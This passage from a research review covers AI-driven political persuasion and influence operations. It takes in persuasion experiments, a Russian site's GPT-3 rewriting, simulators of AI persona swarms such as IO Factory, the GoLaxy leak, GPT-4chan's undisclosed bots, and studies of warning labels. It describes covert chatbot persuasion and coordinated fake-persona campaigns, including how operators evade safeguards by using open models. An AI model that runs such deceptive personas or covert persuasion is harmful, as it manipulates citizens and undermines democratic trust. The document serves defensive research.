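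Tailoring the conversation to a participant's views and background added surprisingly little, about 0.4 points. This is a reason to doubt that psychological profiles like GoLaxy's improve a message's wording much, though they could still help a campaign decide whom to contact.

### Newer models against people and adverts

By 2026 the best hosted models could beat skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had been paid to prepare for about eight hours. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

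The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it no longer beat debaters who had since received extra coaching. In a covert campaign, a supposed neighbour who answers instantly with 300 words of statistics will look like a machine, so an operator who wants to keep the disguise has to give up most of the advantage. The operator can still run a thousand copies of a persuader as good as a champion debater.

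Models have also become more persuasive than political adverts in survey experiments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign adverts in tests on 10,417 people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. A conversation raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The four hosted models in that experiment argued the assigned side in every conversation, so ordinary refusals would not have stopped a campaign from using them this way.

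Safeguards had more effect when the message was false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that several models could substantially raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Instructing the models to use only accurate information greatly reduced the increase in belief, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Someone running an open-weight model can leave that instruction out.

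Opinion scores may also be a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated, so a developer who measures only attitudes before a release could misjudge how well the model would get people to act.

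### What changed at DC Weekly

Evidence from a real operation is much rarer. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is a study of DC Weekly, a site in a Russian influence operation that posed as an American news outlet. The site had been copying other outlets' articles almost word for word. On 20 September 2023 it began rewriting them with GPT-3, a hosted OpenAI model. Stray remarks in the published text revealed the model's use. The researchers had a nearly complete record of the site and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November.

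The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline, because output had fallen in the two months before the switch and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the gain. The site also began to use a wider range of sources. It had relied mostly on outlets that already had the slant it wanted, but it could now translate Russian state media and rewrite mainstream American news with a hostile slant.

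To measure variety, the researchers estimated the share pᵢ of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics, and calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The value is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article mixes more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The change in sources is better evidence that the site broadened, because this value measures only the mix of topics within each article. A site that ran one story purely about crime and another purely about war would score zero.

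The articles did not become more persuasive. The researchers surveyed 880 Americans to compare ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch with ten from after it. Both sets moved readers towards the article's main claim. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier experiment, which found that GPT-3's output could be as persuasive as real foreign propaganda under some conditions if a person edited the model's instructions or selected its best output.

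So the model gave DC Weekly more text of about the same quality. Nobody knows how much influence that added, since Wack and colleagues had no readership figures and can't rule out other changes at the site around the same time. As on CopyCop's sites, the rewritten news was probably mainly a backdrop for invented stories, such as one about Ukraine's president buying yachts. Publishing 2.4 times as much rewritten news would not necessarily help such stories reach more people.

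### Whether distribution is the bottleneck

Many researchers think better text adds little to a campaign's effect because campaigns are short of attention and trust. In a 2025 study, Chen, Kalla and colleagues separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and deciding whether to accept it. Most experiments guarantee the first step by paying participants. Including the cost of getting voters' attention, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. However, a campaign could expand its conventional work much more easily.

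*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely even ten times as persuasive as an average one. An operator would therefore usually gain more from a popular account than from a better model.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a persuader better than any human, the results should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. The lack of visible results is weaker evidence about covert campaigns than about open ones, because a successful covert campaign may never come to light. Still,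 most of the operations OpenAI has exposed drew little engagement, which fits the sceptics' view.

Their opponents reply that models change how messages are distributed as well as how they are written. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that coordinated fake personas could serve as an audience for one another and create the appearance of local support. Models can also conduct conversations, each of which until recently took up a person's time. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Text messages can be used to start conversations with people who did not seek them out. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that American campaigns were experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters,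 and sometimes to persuade them.

An example shows what the two sides disagree about. The invented ten-person firm from the discussion of graded release has six weeks before a vote. It texts a million people, and one in 50 of them has a 14-minute conversation. Ten employees holding those 20,000 conversations one at a time would need almost 12 working weeks, but a model could finish before the vote. If each conversation raises support by 10 percentage points, the firm gains about 2,000 supporters. Perhaps 800 of them remain after a month, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect lasted that long.

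If only one person in 1,000 talks at any length, the firm gains 100 supporters at first, and its staff could have held all the conversations themselves in about three days. The model then saves some wages but changes almost nothing else. Which of these cases is closer to the truth depends on how many people would talk at length without being paid.

### Paid participants and an unwilling public

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much of AI's persuasive effect remains in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified version. At the end, some of those others had a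 single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The shift of one percentage point is too small to distinguish from zero. There were few openings for the argument, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on work and money. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen, but 40 per cent still never encountered the argument.

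The effect was small only partly because the argument rarely came up. Even among people who encountered it, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to raise it shifted no more than the rest. A passing remark is evidently much weaker than a conversation about the subject. Some users also noticed, and the group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

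This experiment is good evidence that survey results overstate what a company could achieve by secretly adjusting its own chatbot, but it is less direct evidence about influence operations. A campaign that uses fake accounts doesn't have to wait for a user to mention the economy, and it can discard an account that arouses suspicion. But it starts without the trust people place in a tool they use every day. The participants were still paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so even this study doesn't show how many people would talk politics with a stranger who texts them.

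In a separate survey experiment, Velez and colleagues had people hold one conversation about basic income with either DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, or Claude Sonnet 5, a hosted one. DeepSeek moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82, with standard errors of about 0.1 each. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that an operator limited to the open model would get about 69 per cent of the hosted model's effect in conversation.

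Publishing a model as persuasive as Claude would then raise the invented firm's gain by about 45 per cent. That means 45 extra supporters for every million texts if one recipient in 1,000 talks to the model, and about 900 if one in 50 does. A developer can measure how much more persuasive a model is than another before releasing it, but the reply rate has to come from actual campaigns. American campaigns that texted voters in 2026 should have it in their records.

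## Whether simulated audiences help attackers or defenders more

The people running a campaign learn its reply rate only after they have sent the messages. A good audience simulator would give both them and defenders some idea of the rate beforehand, while a poor one would help neither. How much each side gained from a good one would depend on what it could already find out.

### How well models imitate survey answers

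Early attempts to simulate audiences were encouraging. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed backstories drawn from real survey respondents. According to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), the model's answers matched the spread of human answers and how answers to different questions were related. The Stanford team's simulations of interviewees also reproduced fairly well the opinions those people already held.

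The same paper reports that models do worst on socially sensitive topics, where their answers lean towards what sounds respectable. This is a problem for people running a covert campaign, who may be looking for a resentment that people don't readily admit to.

Models can also understate how much people differ. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a model that might capture how people differ over paying $4 more for an oat-milk latte, yet give uniform or misleading answers about banning gas stoves. Without human answers for comparison, the user can't easily tell whether the model's answers to a given question are reliable.

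Using a bigger model may not fix the failures of simulated audiences. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen and Zhu (2026) tested four models on an American survey and an international one, describing each simulated person by demographic facts. The same failures appeared in both surveys and in every model, from one with 8 billion parameters to a leading model.

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) explains that a simulator can make large errors in both the mix of people and their answers and still produce an accurate total, because the errors can cancel out. In this invented example, the question is whether people oppose the river law.

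| | Real province | Simulated province |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 60% of people, 70% opposed | 40% of people, 90% opposed |
| Townspeople | 40% of people, 30% opposed | 60% of people, 30% opposed |
| Everyone | 54% opposed | 54% opposed |

A pollster who wanted only the total would be satisfied, but a campaign targeting farmers would find far less support than it expected.

### Predicting a reaction to something new

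Campaigns care more about how a message will change people's opinions than about what those opinions are now. GPT-4 has predicted such changes better than the survey failures might suggest. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which it predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have remembered the results. Another study, of economic field experiments, found blind spots around gender, ethnicity and social norms, which are common subjects of influence operations.

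The size of an effect is harder to predict. Hou and Wang compared GPT-4's estimates with human results and found that the model's effect was larger in 68.4 per cent of scenario replications and 52.9 per cent of text-based survey experiments. Evenly balanced errors would give about 50 per cent, so the model showed a noticeable tendency to exaggerate in the scenario replications and barely any in the survey experiments.

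Clicks are closer than survey answers to what a campaign sees. The website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story on its readers, and researchers now use the records to check simulated audiences. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) summarises several of these checks. In one, raw model outputs recovered only 39 per cent of the real effect. In another, a panel of ten simulated personas ranked headlines worse than a single prompt describing a generic reader. In a third, a language model fine-tuned for the task picked the winning headline 46.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent for a simple regression on numerical summaries of the text.

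The 39 per cent figure is less damaging than it sounds. If a simulator shrinks every effect by the same proportion, it still puts the messages in the right order, and the order may be all a campaign needs. Suppose the mining company has four messages that would win over 100, 80, 60 and 40 people. Choosing at random gains 70 on average. A tool that finds the best message 47 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks at random from the other three, gains

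0.47 × 100 + 0.53 × 60 ≈ 79

But if the company's staff would have found the best message 40 per cent of the time on their own, they would have gained 76 people, and the tool adds only three.

Because regression and the language model performed almost equally well, someone with a good archive of past tests could get almost the same forecasts from ordinary statistics, whether or not the model is openly released. In that case, protecting the archive would matter more than restricting the model.

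### A simulated platform

Forecasting how a message spreads is harder than forecasting one reader's reaction. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an open simulator of sites such as X and Reddit for up to a million users, each run by a language model. A recommendation system selects the posts each user sees, and the user can like, repost, comment, follow someone or do nothing.

Yang and colleagues tested their simulation on 198 posts that had spread on Twitter, using the profiles and follower networks of the people involved. The simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30 per cent on their error measure. The simulation matched the number of people who took part fairly well, but its chains of reposts were too short. Yang and colleagues suspect that their recommendation system and user profiles were too simple to represent the people in the middle of a chain.

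They also repeated an experiment in which a comment starts with one like, one dislike or neither. After a dislike, real people tended to push the score back up, while simulated users added more dislikes. Trusting this simulator would lead a campaign to overrate the value of fake dislikes and a platform to worry about them too much.

### IO Factory

IO Factory, whose belief formula appeared near the start, simulates whole influence campaigns on OASIS. The simulated civilians have personas and follow one another. The operators look like ordinary accounts but receive private instructions from an AI manager, which reads progress reports and revises its guidance.

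Olejnik and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B, which has open weights, for their matched runs with and without 1,000 operators among 10,000 civilians. One design promoted insect-eating and trust in Russia together, and the other attacked trust in public institutions.

| | Support for eating insects | Trust in Russia | Trust in public institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the intended direction, on a 0–10 scale | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.336 |
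| Measured encounters with a post that changed a belief | 29.3% | 33.5% | 90.4% |
| Civilians' posts about the topic at the end | 1.0% | 2.9% | 42.6% |

Nobody has shown what 0.336 of a point on the simulator's own scale would mean in a survey or an election. The shifts also depend on settings the researchers chose. Every change of belief is proportional to λ, the general rate at which beliefs move, so doubling λ would roughly double the shifts, at least until beliefs reached the ends of the scale. The shifts are statistically significant, but this only means that the simulator produces them reliably, and running it more times would add no evidence about people.

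Several features of the simulation favour the campaign. One account in 11 belonged to an operator, and about half the civilians interacted with an operator. Real campaigns can have much narrower reach. Schroeder and colleagues point out that in Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The simulated manager also receives reports of how far civilians' beliefs have moved, whereas a real organiser sees only likes, replies and perhaps a poll. The runs used a single model, so the model that wrote the propaganda seems also to have judged how persuasive it was.

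An organiser might still learn something about timing from IO Factory. In the runs on public institutions, beliefs moved most while operators were amplifying existing material. In the other design, most of the movement came earlier, when operators first published the material. But an organiser working on a third topic would not know which pattern to expect.

Neither the paper nor Olejnik's blog post, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, links to the code, and no public copy seems to exist. Both describe defensive uses, but neither discusses how someone might misuse the system. The post also makes much bolder claims than the paper. It states that IO Factory can pursue any change in a population "that can be represented and measured", while the paper disclaims any finding about real-world persuasion. A prospective buyer who read only the post could think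 the system was a proven weapon, much as Simulmatics' customers did.

Keeping the code private probably offers limited protection. OASIS is public, Gemma is free to download, and the paper describes the formula, the ten phases and the roles of the accounts. Its trial runs with the Qwen and GLM model families suggest that the choice of model isn't critical. A capable team could build something similar, but would have to work out many details itself. Olejnik and colleagues want IO Factory to become shared research infrastructure, so they may still have to decide whether to release the code.

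### What defenders could learn

Researchers outside the social media companies can rarely see enough of a platform to follow a coordinated campaign, and they can't test one on the public. *Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* calls large studies of manipulation in real settings ethically and logistically impractical. Schroeder and colleagues, three of whom later worked on IO Factory, argue that simulation may be the only reliable way for defenders to see how swarms of AI personas behave, because defenders can't access the operators' own systems. Researchers would place such personas in a copy of a platform's network, record what they do and use the records to improve detectors.

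Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tried this on a small scale by putting 10 operators among 40 ordinary users whose profiles came from real Twitter accounts in the 2020 American election. The operators had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version they knew only this goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in the last they held regular meetings to agree on tactics. Each version ran three times.

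| | Goal only | Teammates named | Regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reposts that went to fellow operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of what operators reposted (ordinary users: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Reposts by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Operators clustered heavily even when nobody had told them who was on their side. If they had reposted everyone equally, only about 18 per cent of their reposts would have gone to one another. The clustering is useful to defenders because it suggests that a platform could look for unusual clusters without needing evidence of central control. Operators got more reposts as they became better organised, but they did not reach a more varied audience.

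Orlando and colleagues conclude that simply knowing who one's teammates are produces almost as much coordination as holding meetings. Their main text says the operators had no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but their appendix describes the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the increase may therefore come from the operators following instructions rather than from knowing their teammates.

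All 50 users ran on the same Llama model, so a detector trained on their activity might learn patterns specific to that model instead of patterns common to covert campaigns. Operators who used several models, or employed people, could look quite different. Orlando and colleagues plan to compare their simulated operators with records of real operations, which would show how serious this problem is.

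They also published their code and an interactive display. In their ethics statement, they defend this by saying that documenting these dynamics openly supports transparency and defence, and that the work avoids "actionable prescriptions for real-world campaigns". The second claim is reasonable for a study of 50 simulated users. It would be harder to make for a simulator that had proved accurate, because people can use an accurate simulator to produce such prescriptions even if the paper contains none.

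So far the published work covers attacks more than defences. IO Factory's reported runs test campaigns but no countermeasures, and Olejnik and colleagues list moderation, counter-campaigns and advance warnings to audiences as future work. The defensive benefits of a simulator can't count in favour of releasing it until someone has done that work.

### Testing messages in simulation and in public

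An attacker could test hundreds of messages on a simulated audience without posting any of them. Nobody outside the campaign would see the rejected messages, and the campaign would risk fewer accounts. This is the main worry about the technology, and the Upworthy results suggest that even a mediocre forecaster could help somewhat.

But attackers can also test messages on real people, by posting two versions and seeing which one spreads. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI personas to do this on live platforms, perhaps running millions of small tests and quickly spreading the most successful versions. Real reactions are better evidence than simulated ones, and they can be faster to collect. Orlando and colleagues' simulation took about an hour of computing per step, so a single 50-step run with 50 users lasted around two days. In that time a campaign could have tested several messages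 on real people. Defenders therefore need simulators more than attackers do, because they can't ethically experiment with covert propaganda on the public.

Errors in simulated audiences usually harm attackers less than defenders. A campaign that posts a dull message because of a bad simulation has wasted one post, but a platform that adopts a bad detector for the same reason may silence thousands of genuine users. Attackers can also use the response to each post to correct their forecasts, while an outside researcher may have no real campaign to check against.

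Whether simulated audiences help attackers or defenders more depends largely on who has real data to correct the simulator. Large platforms have the most, and campaigns at least have the responses to their own posts. Universities and small newsrooms, the defenders open release is supposed to help, often have neither kind of data. Publishing a simulator would help them more if platforms also gave researchers privacy-protected access to data, as Schroeder and colleagues recommend.

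### What the GoLaxy documents establish

The leaked documents from GoLaxy show a company trying to profile and imitate an audience for covert purposes. The Online Citizen reports on an analysis of them by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei. The files range from detailed personal profiles to sales pitches, so they support some claims much better than others.

| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
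|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy profiled Taiwanese politicians | The files include 170 detailed profiles | Documented |
| It planned to imitate its target audiences | A project outline calls for at least 100 personas able to converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English | Documented, but only as a plan |
| It worked for the Chinese military | Its own client list names a unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan | The company's statement |
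| It ran particular fake accounts | Doublethink Lab identified four, citing links between two of them and GoLaxy engineers | Inferred |
| Its campaigns had political effects | The company says so in the documents | An unproven claim |
| Simulated audiences improved its messages | The reported plan is for personas that talk to people, not forecasts of how people will react | Not shown |

The outline describes simulating an audience's preferences, ways of thinking and style of language, but the purpose was to generate content through personas that could pass as members of that audience, such as Taiwanese voters. GoLaxy may also have tested messages on simulated voters, but this plan is not evidence that it did.

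According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), a company representative said that the firm provides business intelligence, and denied that it had built a bot network or tools for psychologically profiling individuals. Defense One (2025) reports that there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls the firm, although the researchers who found the documents think it has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies.

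Those researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University, wrote in the Tribune essay that AI propaganda was already "operational, sophisticated". *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a later analysis, is more cautious. It reports that the accounts identified from the files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook and complained of limited funding. A better simulator would not solve these distribution and funding problems.

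GoLaxy is also less unusual than the headlines suggested. Ohlberg places it in a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mostly within China, for customers that include hospitals, courts and universities. Some of these firms build their products on DeepSeek's R1, an open model, and GoLaxy has said that DeepSeek's technology improved its monitoring. Open weights have therefore probably helped companies that study audiences for the Chinese state. But the files also describe a database with about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan, and access to that data does not depend on whether models are open or restricted.

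### What a convincing test would look like

A lawful campaign could show whether simulators improve messages. Suppose a health department writes 200 pairs of vaccination reminders. Before sending them, its staff and a simulator each predict which reminder in every pair will lead to more bookings. The department then sends each version to a randomly chosen group of residents. Random guessing would pick the better reminder about 100 times. If the staff were right 120 times and the simulator 140, the simulator could help the department choose better reminders, and a gap that large would be unlikely to come from luck alone.

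The test should also include a simple regression trained on past reminders and a small live trial of each pair. If either did as well as the simulator, an attacker would gain little from the simulator. The reminders would have to be new, so that the model could not have seen their results in training. The department should count bookings, because people may click on a reminder without booking.

Platforms could run a similar test for defence, using their records of covert networks they have already removed. A platform could train one detector on simulated swarms and another on older real networks, then see which finds more of the recent networks without flagging more genuine users. If the detector trained on simulations did better, that would be a solid case for giving defenders better simulators.

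Evidence about a covert campaign would have to come from its own records. Investigators would need dated forecasts, the messages the operators chose because of them, and a comparison of the response to those messages with the response to other messages from the same accounts. A company that hosts a model might see the forecasts in its logs and could look for the posts. If the operators ran the simulator on their own machines, investigators would probably need another leak.

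## Whether publishing warnings and findings reduces misuse

A risk disclosure reduces misuse only if somebody acts differently after reading it. The readers who matter are other researchers, the people who defend against influence operations, the people who run them, and the public. Any of them could also react in a way that increases harm.

| Audience | How a disclosure could reduce harm | How it could increase harm |
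|---|---|---|
| Researchers | They change a design, hold back a tool or work on a defence | They treat a paragraph of caution as permission to publish |
| Defenders | They look for the misuse described, or fix the weakness | They spend effort on a threat that never arrives |
| The public | People discount covert propaganda | People discount true information as well |
| Attackers | They expect to be caught and give up | They learn of a method they had not considered |

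There is a good deal of evidence about how warnings affect the public, some about how they affect researchers, and almost none about whether they have ever deterred an attacker.

### What researchers do when they have to write about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and about 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. In a separate survey of authors, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the task.

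The longest statement of the year, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which discussed possible misuse in detail. OpenAI offered the model only through hosted access rather than releasing it openly.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year and asked authors to fill in a checklist instead. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined the checklists from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and found that authors often treated the question about risks as optional or gave superficial answers, such as saying their work posed none.

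*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what authors did, rather than what they wrote. It used ICLR, another large conference, because ICLR publishes rejected papers along with their reviews, and reviewers there can flag a paper for ethical concerns. The team compared versions of 446 flagged papers that their authors had later resubmitted or posted elsewhere. In 217 cases nothing relevant had changed, and in another 153 the authors had mainly changed how they discussed the problem. Only 76, or 17 per cent, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by restricting access to data or adding a safety evaluation. A closer reading of 25 review histories showed that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

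The 17 per cent figure could be too low, because it misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, or too high, because it includes changes they might have made anyway. Most flags probably had nothing to do with influence operations, since they also cover matters such as privacy and discrimination. Still, a reviewer's objection puts more pressure on authors than a paragraph they write themselves when the work is finished, so it would be surprising if the paragraph led to more changes.

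Reviewing projects earlier looks more promising. *ESR* (2021) describes a university board that reviewed AI projects before researchers could receive money from a major grant programme. Of the researchers who answered a survey or gave interviews, 58 per cent felt that the review had influenced their project's design. People may speak favourably of a process that controls their funding, but the claim is plausible because a team can change a design more easily before building anything. This supports considering misuse early, which a team can do without publishing a warning or a model.

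### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a language model on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is known for hateful content. He then used the model to run bots that posted there without disclosing that they were bots. In one day they wrote about 15,000 posts, more than a tenth of the board's total. Fortune (2022) reported that when Kilcher put the model online, he warned that it was "quite vile".

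He published the model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the company at first left it up. In a comment quoted by the AI Incident Database, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that for the model to stay up, its page and Kilcher's video had to warn clearly about its problems, and that the company had switched off the tool that let visitors try it in a browser. Delangue also thought researchers could learn something from testing the model.

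Other researchers objected on the model's Hugging Face page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*. One of them, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, wanted applicants to register, describe their research and sign an agreement, as they would for sensitive medical data. Kilcher replied there by asking for a concrete harm that people could not have caused with GPT-2, a similar open model or a list of swear words. This is a fair question about marginal risk, but a critic can hardly answer it within days of a release, and by then many people have the file. By the time Hugging Face blocked downloads, the model had been downloaded more than 1,000 times and copies had appeared elsewhere.

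Later that month, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning Kilcher for deploying the bots deceptively, according to The Gradient (2022). The statement accepted that there might be a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech. Peers were evidently willing to punish deception on a live forum, but they were less united about publishing the weights. There is no evidence on whether their anger discouraged anyone else from a similar release.

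### Software flaws, patches and attacks

Computer security has better data on disclosure, because researchers can date when a flaw was announced, patched and attacked. Announcing a flaw pressures the vendor to fix it. Across 420 flaws, vendors took an average of 28 days to produce a patch after disclosure, compared with 65 days when disclosure was delayed.

Attackers also respond to disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, estimated how attacks changed with disclosure and patching. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, but patching a secret one caused a temporary spike, probably because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was and many customers are slow to install it.

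A simple calculation combines the two effects. If attackers strike at a steady rate until the patch arrives, the number of attacks is the daily rate multiplied by the number of days. Disclosure then reduces the total as long as

(attack rate after disclosure) × 28 < (attack rate under secrecy) × 65

or, in other words, as long as it raises the rate less than about 2.3 times. This leaves out the time customers take to install the patch, but it shows why security experts can reasonably favour disclosure. The patch arrives so much sooner that defenders can afford some extra attacks.

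Unlike a software flaw, a weakness exploited by influence operations may have no patch that a warning could speed up. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that many of these campaigns exploit social habits that nobody can update centrally. If a warning doesn't bring a fix sooner, any increase in attacks makes matters worse. The comparison with software works better where one organisation controls the weakness. A platform can close a loophole that lets operators create accounts in bulk, and Meta acted against a Russian network after reviewing information from OpenAI. But a developer can send such information directly to the platform without publishing the model or the warning.

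The nearest human equivalent of a software patch is "prebunking", which means teaching people about manipulation techniques before they encounter them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a field study on YouTube in which short videos helped viewers recognise the techniques. It found few other field studies, and none that measured behaviour such as sharing. People also have to choose to take part, whereas a software patch can install automatically.

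### Labels and warnings on persuasive messages

Telling people that AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about its author. Support rose by 9.74 percentage points on average. The AI label changed the effect by about 0.1 points compared with no label, which was not statistically significant, although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

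Some earlier studies did find that labels weaken a message, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). Studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. People can rate a labelled argument as less persuasive and still move towards its conclusion. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar gap among 2,610 people using a chatbot that flattered them. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot but had limited effect on how far it swayed them.

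A more specific warning worked much better in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) had each person talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What participants saw | Rise in support, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
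| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label probably failed because at least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot anyway. Learning the chatbot's purpose, and that it had been instructed to hide it, cut the chatbot's effect roughly in half.

This is the best evidence that a warning can protect the public, but a covert operator will never supply one. An investigator would have to discover the campaign and warn people while they were still interacting with it. A model's makers can't give that warning at release, because they don't yet know who will misuse the model or for what cause.

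### Warnings about fake videos

People can still believe what a video shows even when they know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the second, people watched an invented official apparently admit to taking a bribe, either in a real recording of an actor or in a deepfake (a realistic video made or altered with AI). They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). A comparison group, who saw a version with the confession hidden by background noise, gave an average rating of −0.29.

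| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, deepfake | Guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed about 63 per cent of the deepfake's effect, measured against the comparison group. The general warning removed almost as much, but it also weakened the effect of the real confession. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the fictional setting may have confused some of them about what counted as evidence. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments in which a specific warning also only partly reduced a fake video's impact.

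General warnings did worse in two larger experiments, with 1,396 and 1,925 Americans. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed some participants a short warning about deepfakes above a political video. The warning made people more suspicious but no better at telling real videos from fake ones. Among those who watched a deepfake, it raised the share who thought it was a deepfake from 24 to 35 per cent, but it also made people doubt a genuine clip of the Republican politician Mitt Romney.

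The harm from warning voters about fake videos depends on how common the fakes are. Suppose a voter sees 1,000 political videos, 20 of them fake, and a warning makes the voter 11 percentage points more likely to doubt each one. The voter would then doubt roughly two more fakes and roughly 108 more real videos.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headline labels with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered belief in it whether it was true or false, though only a third as much as labeling it as false.

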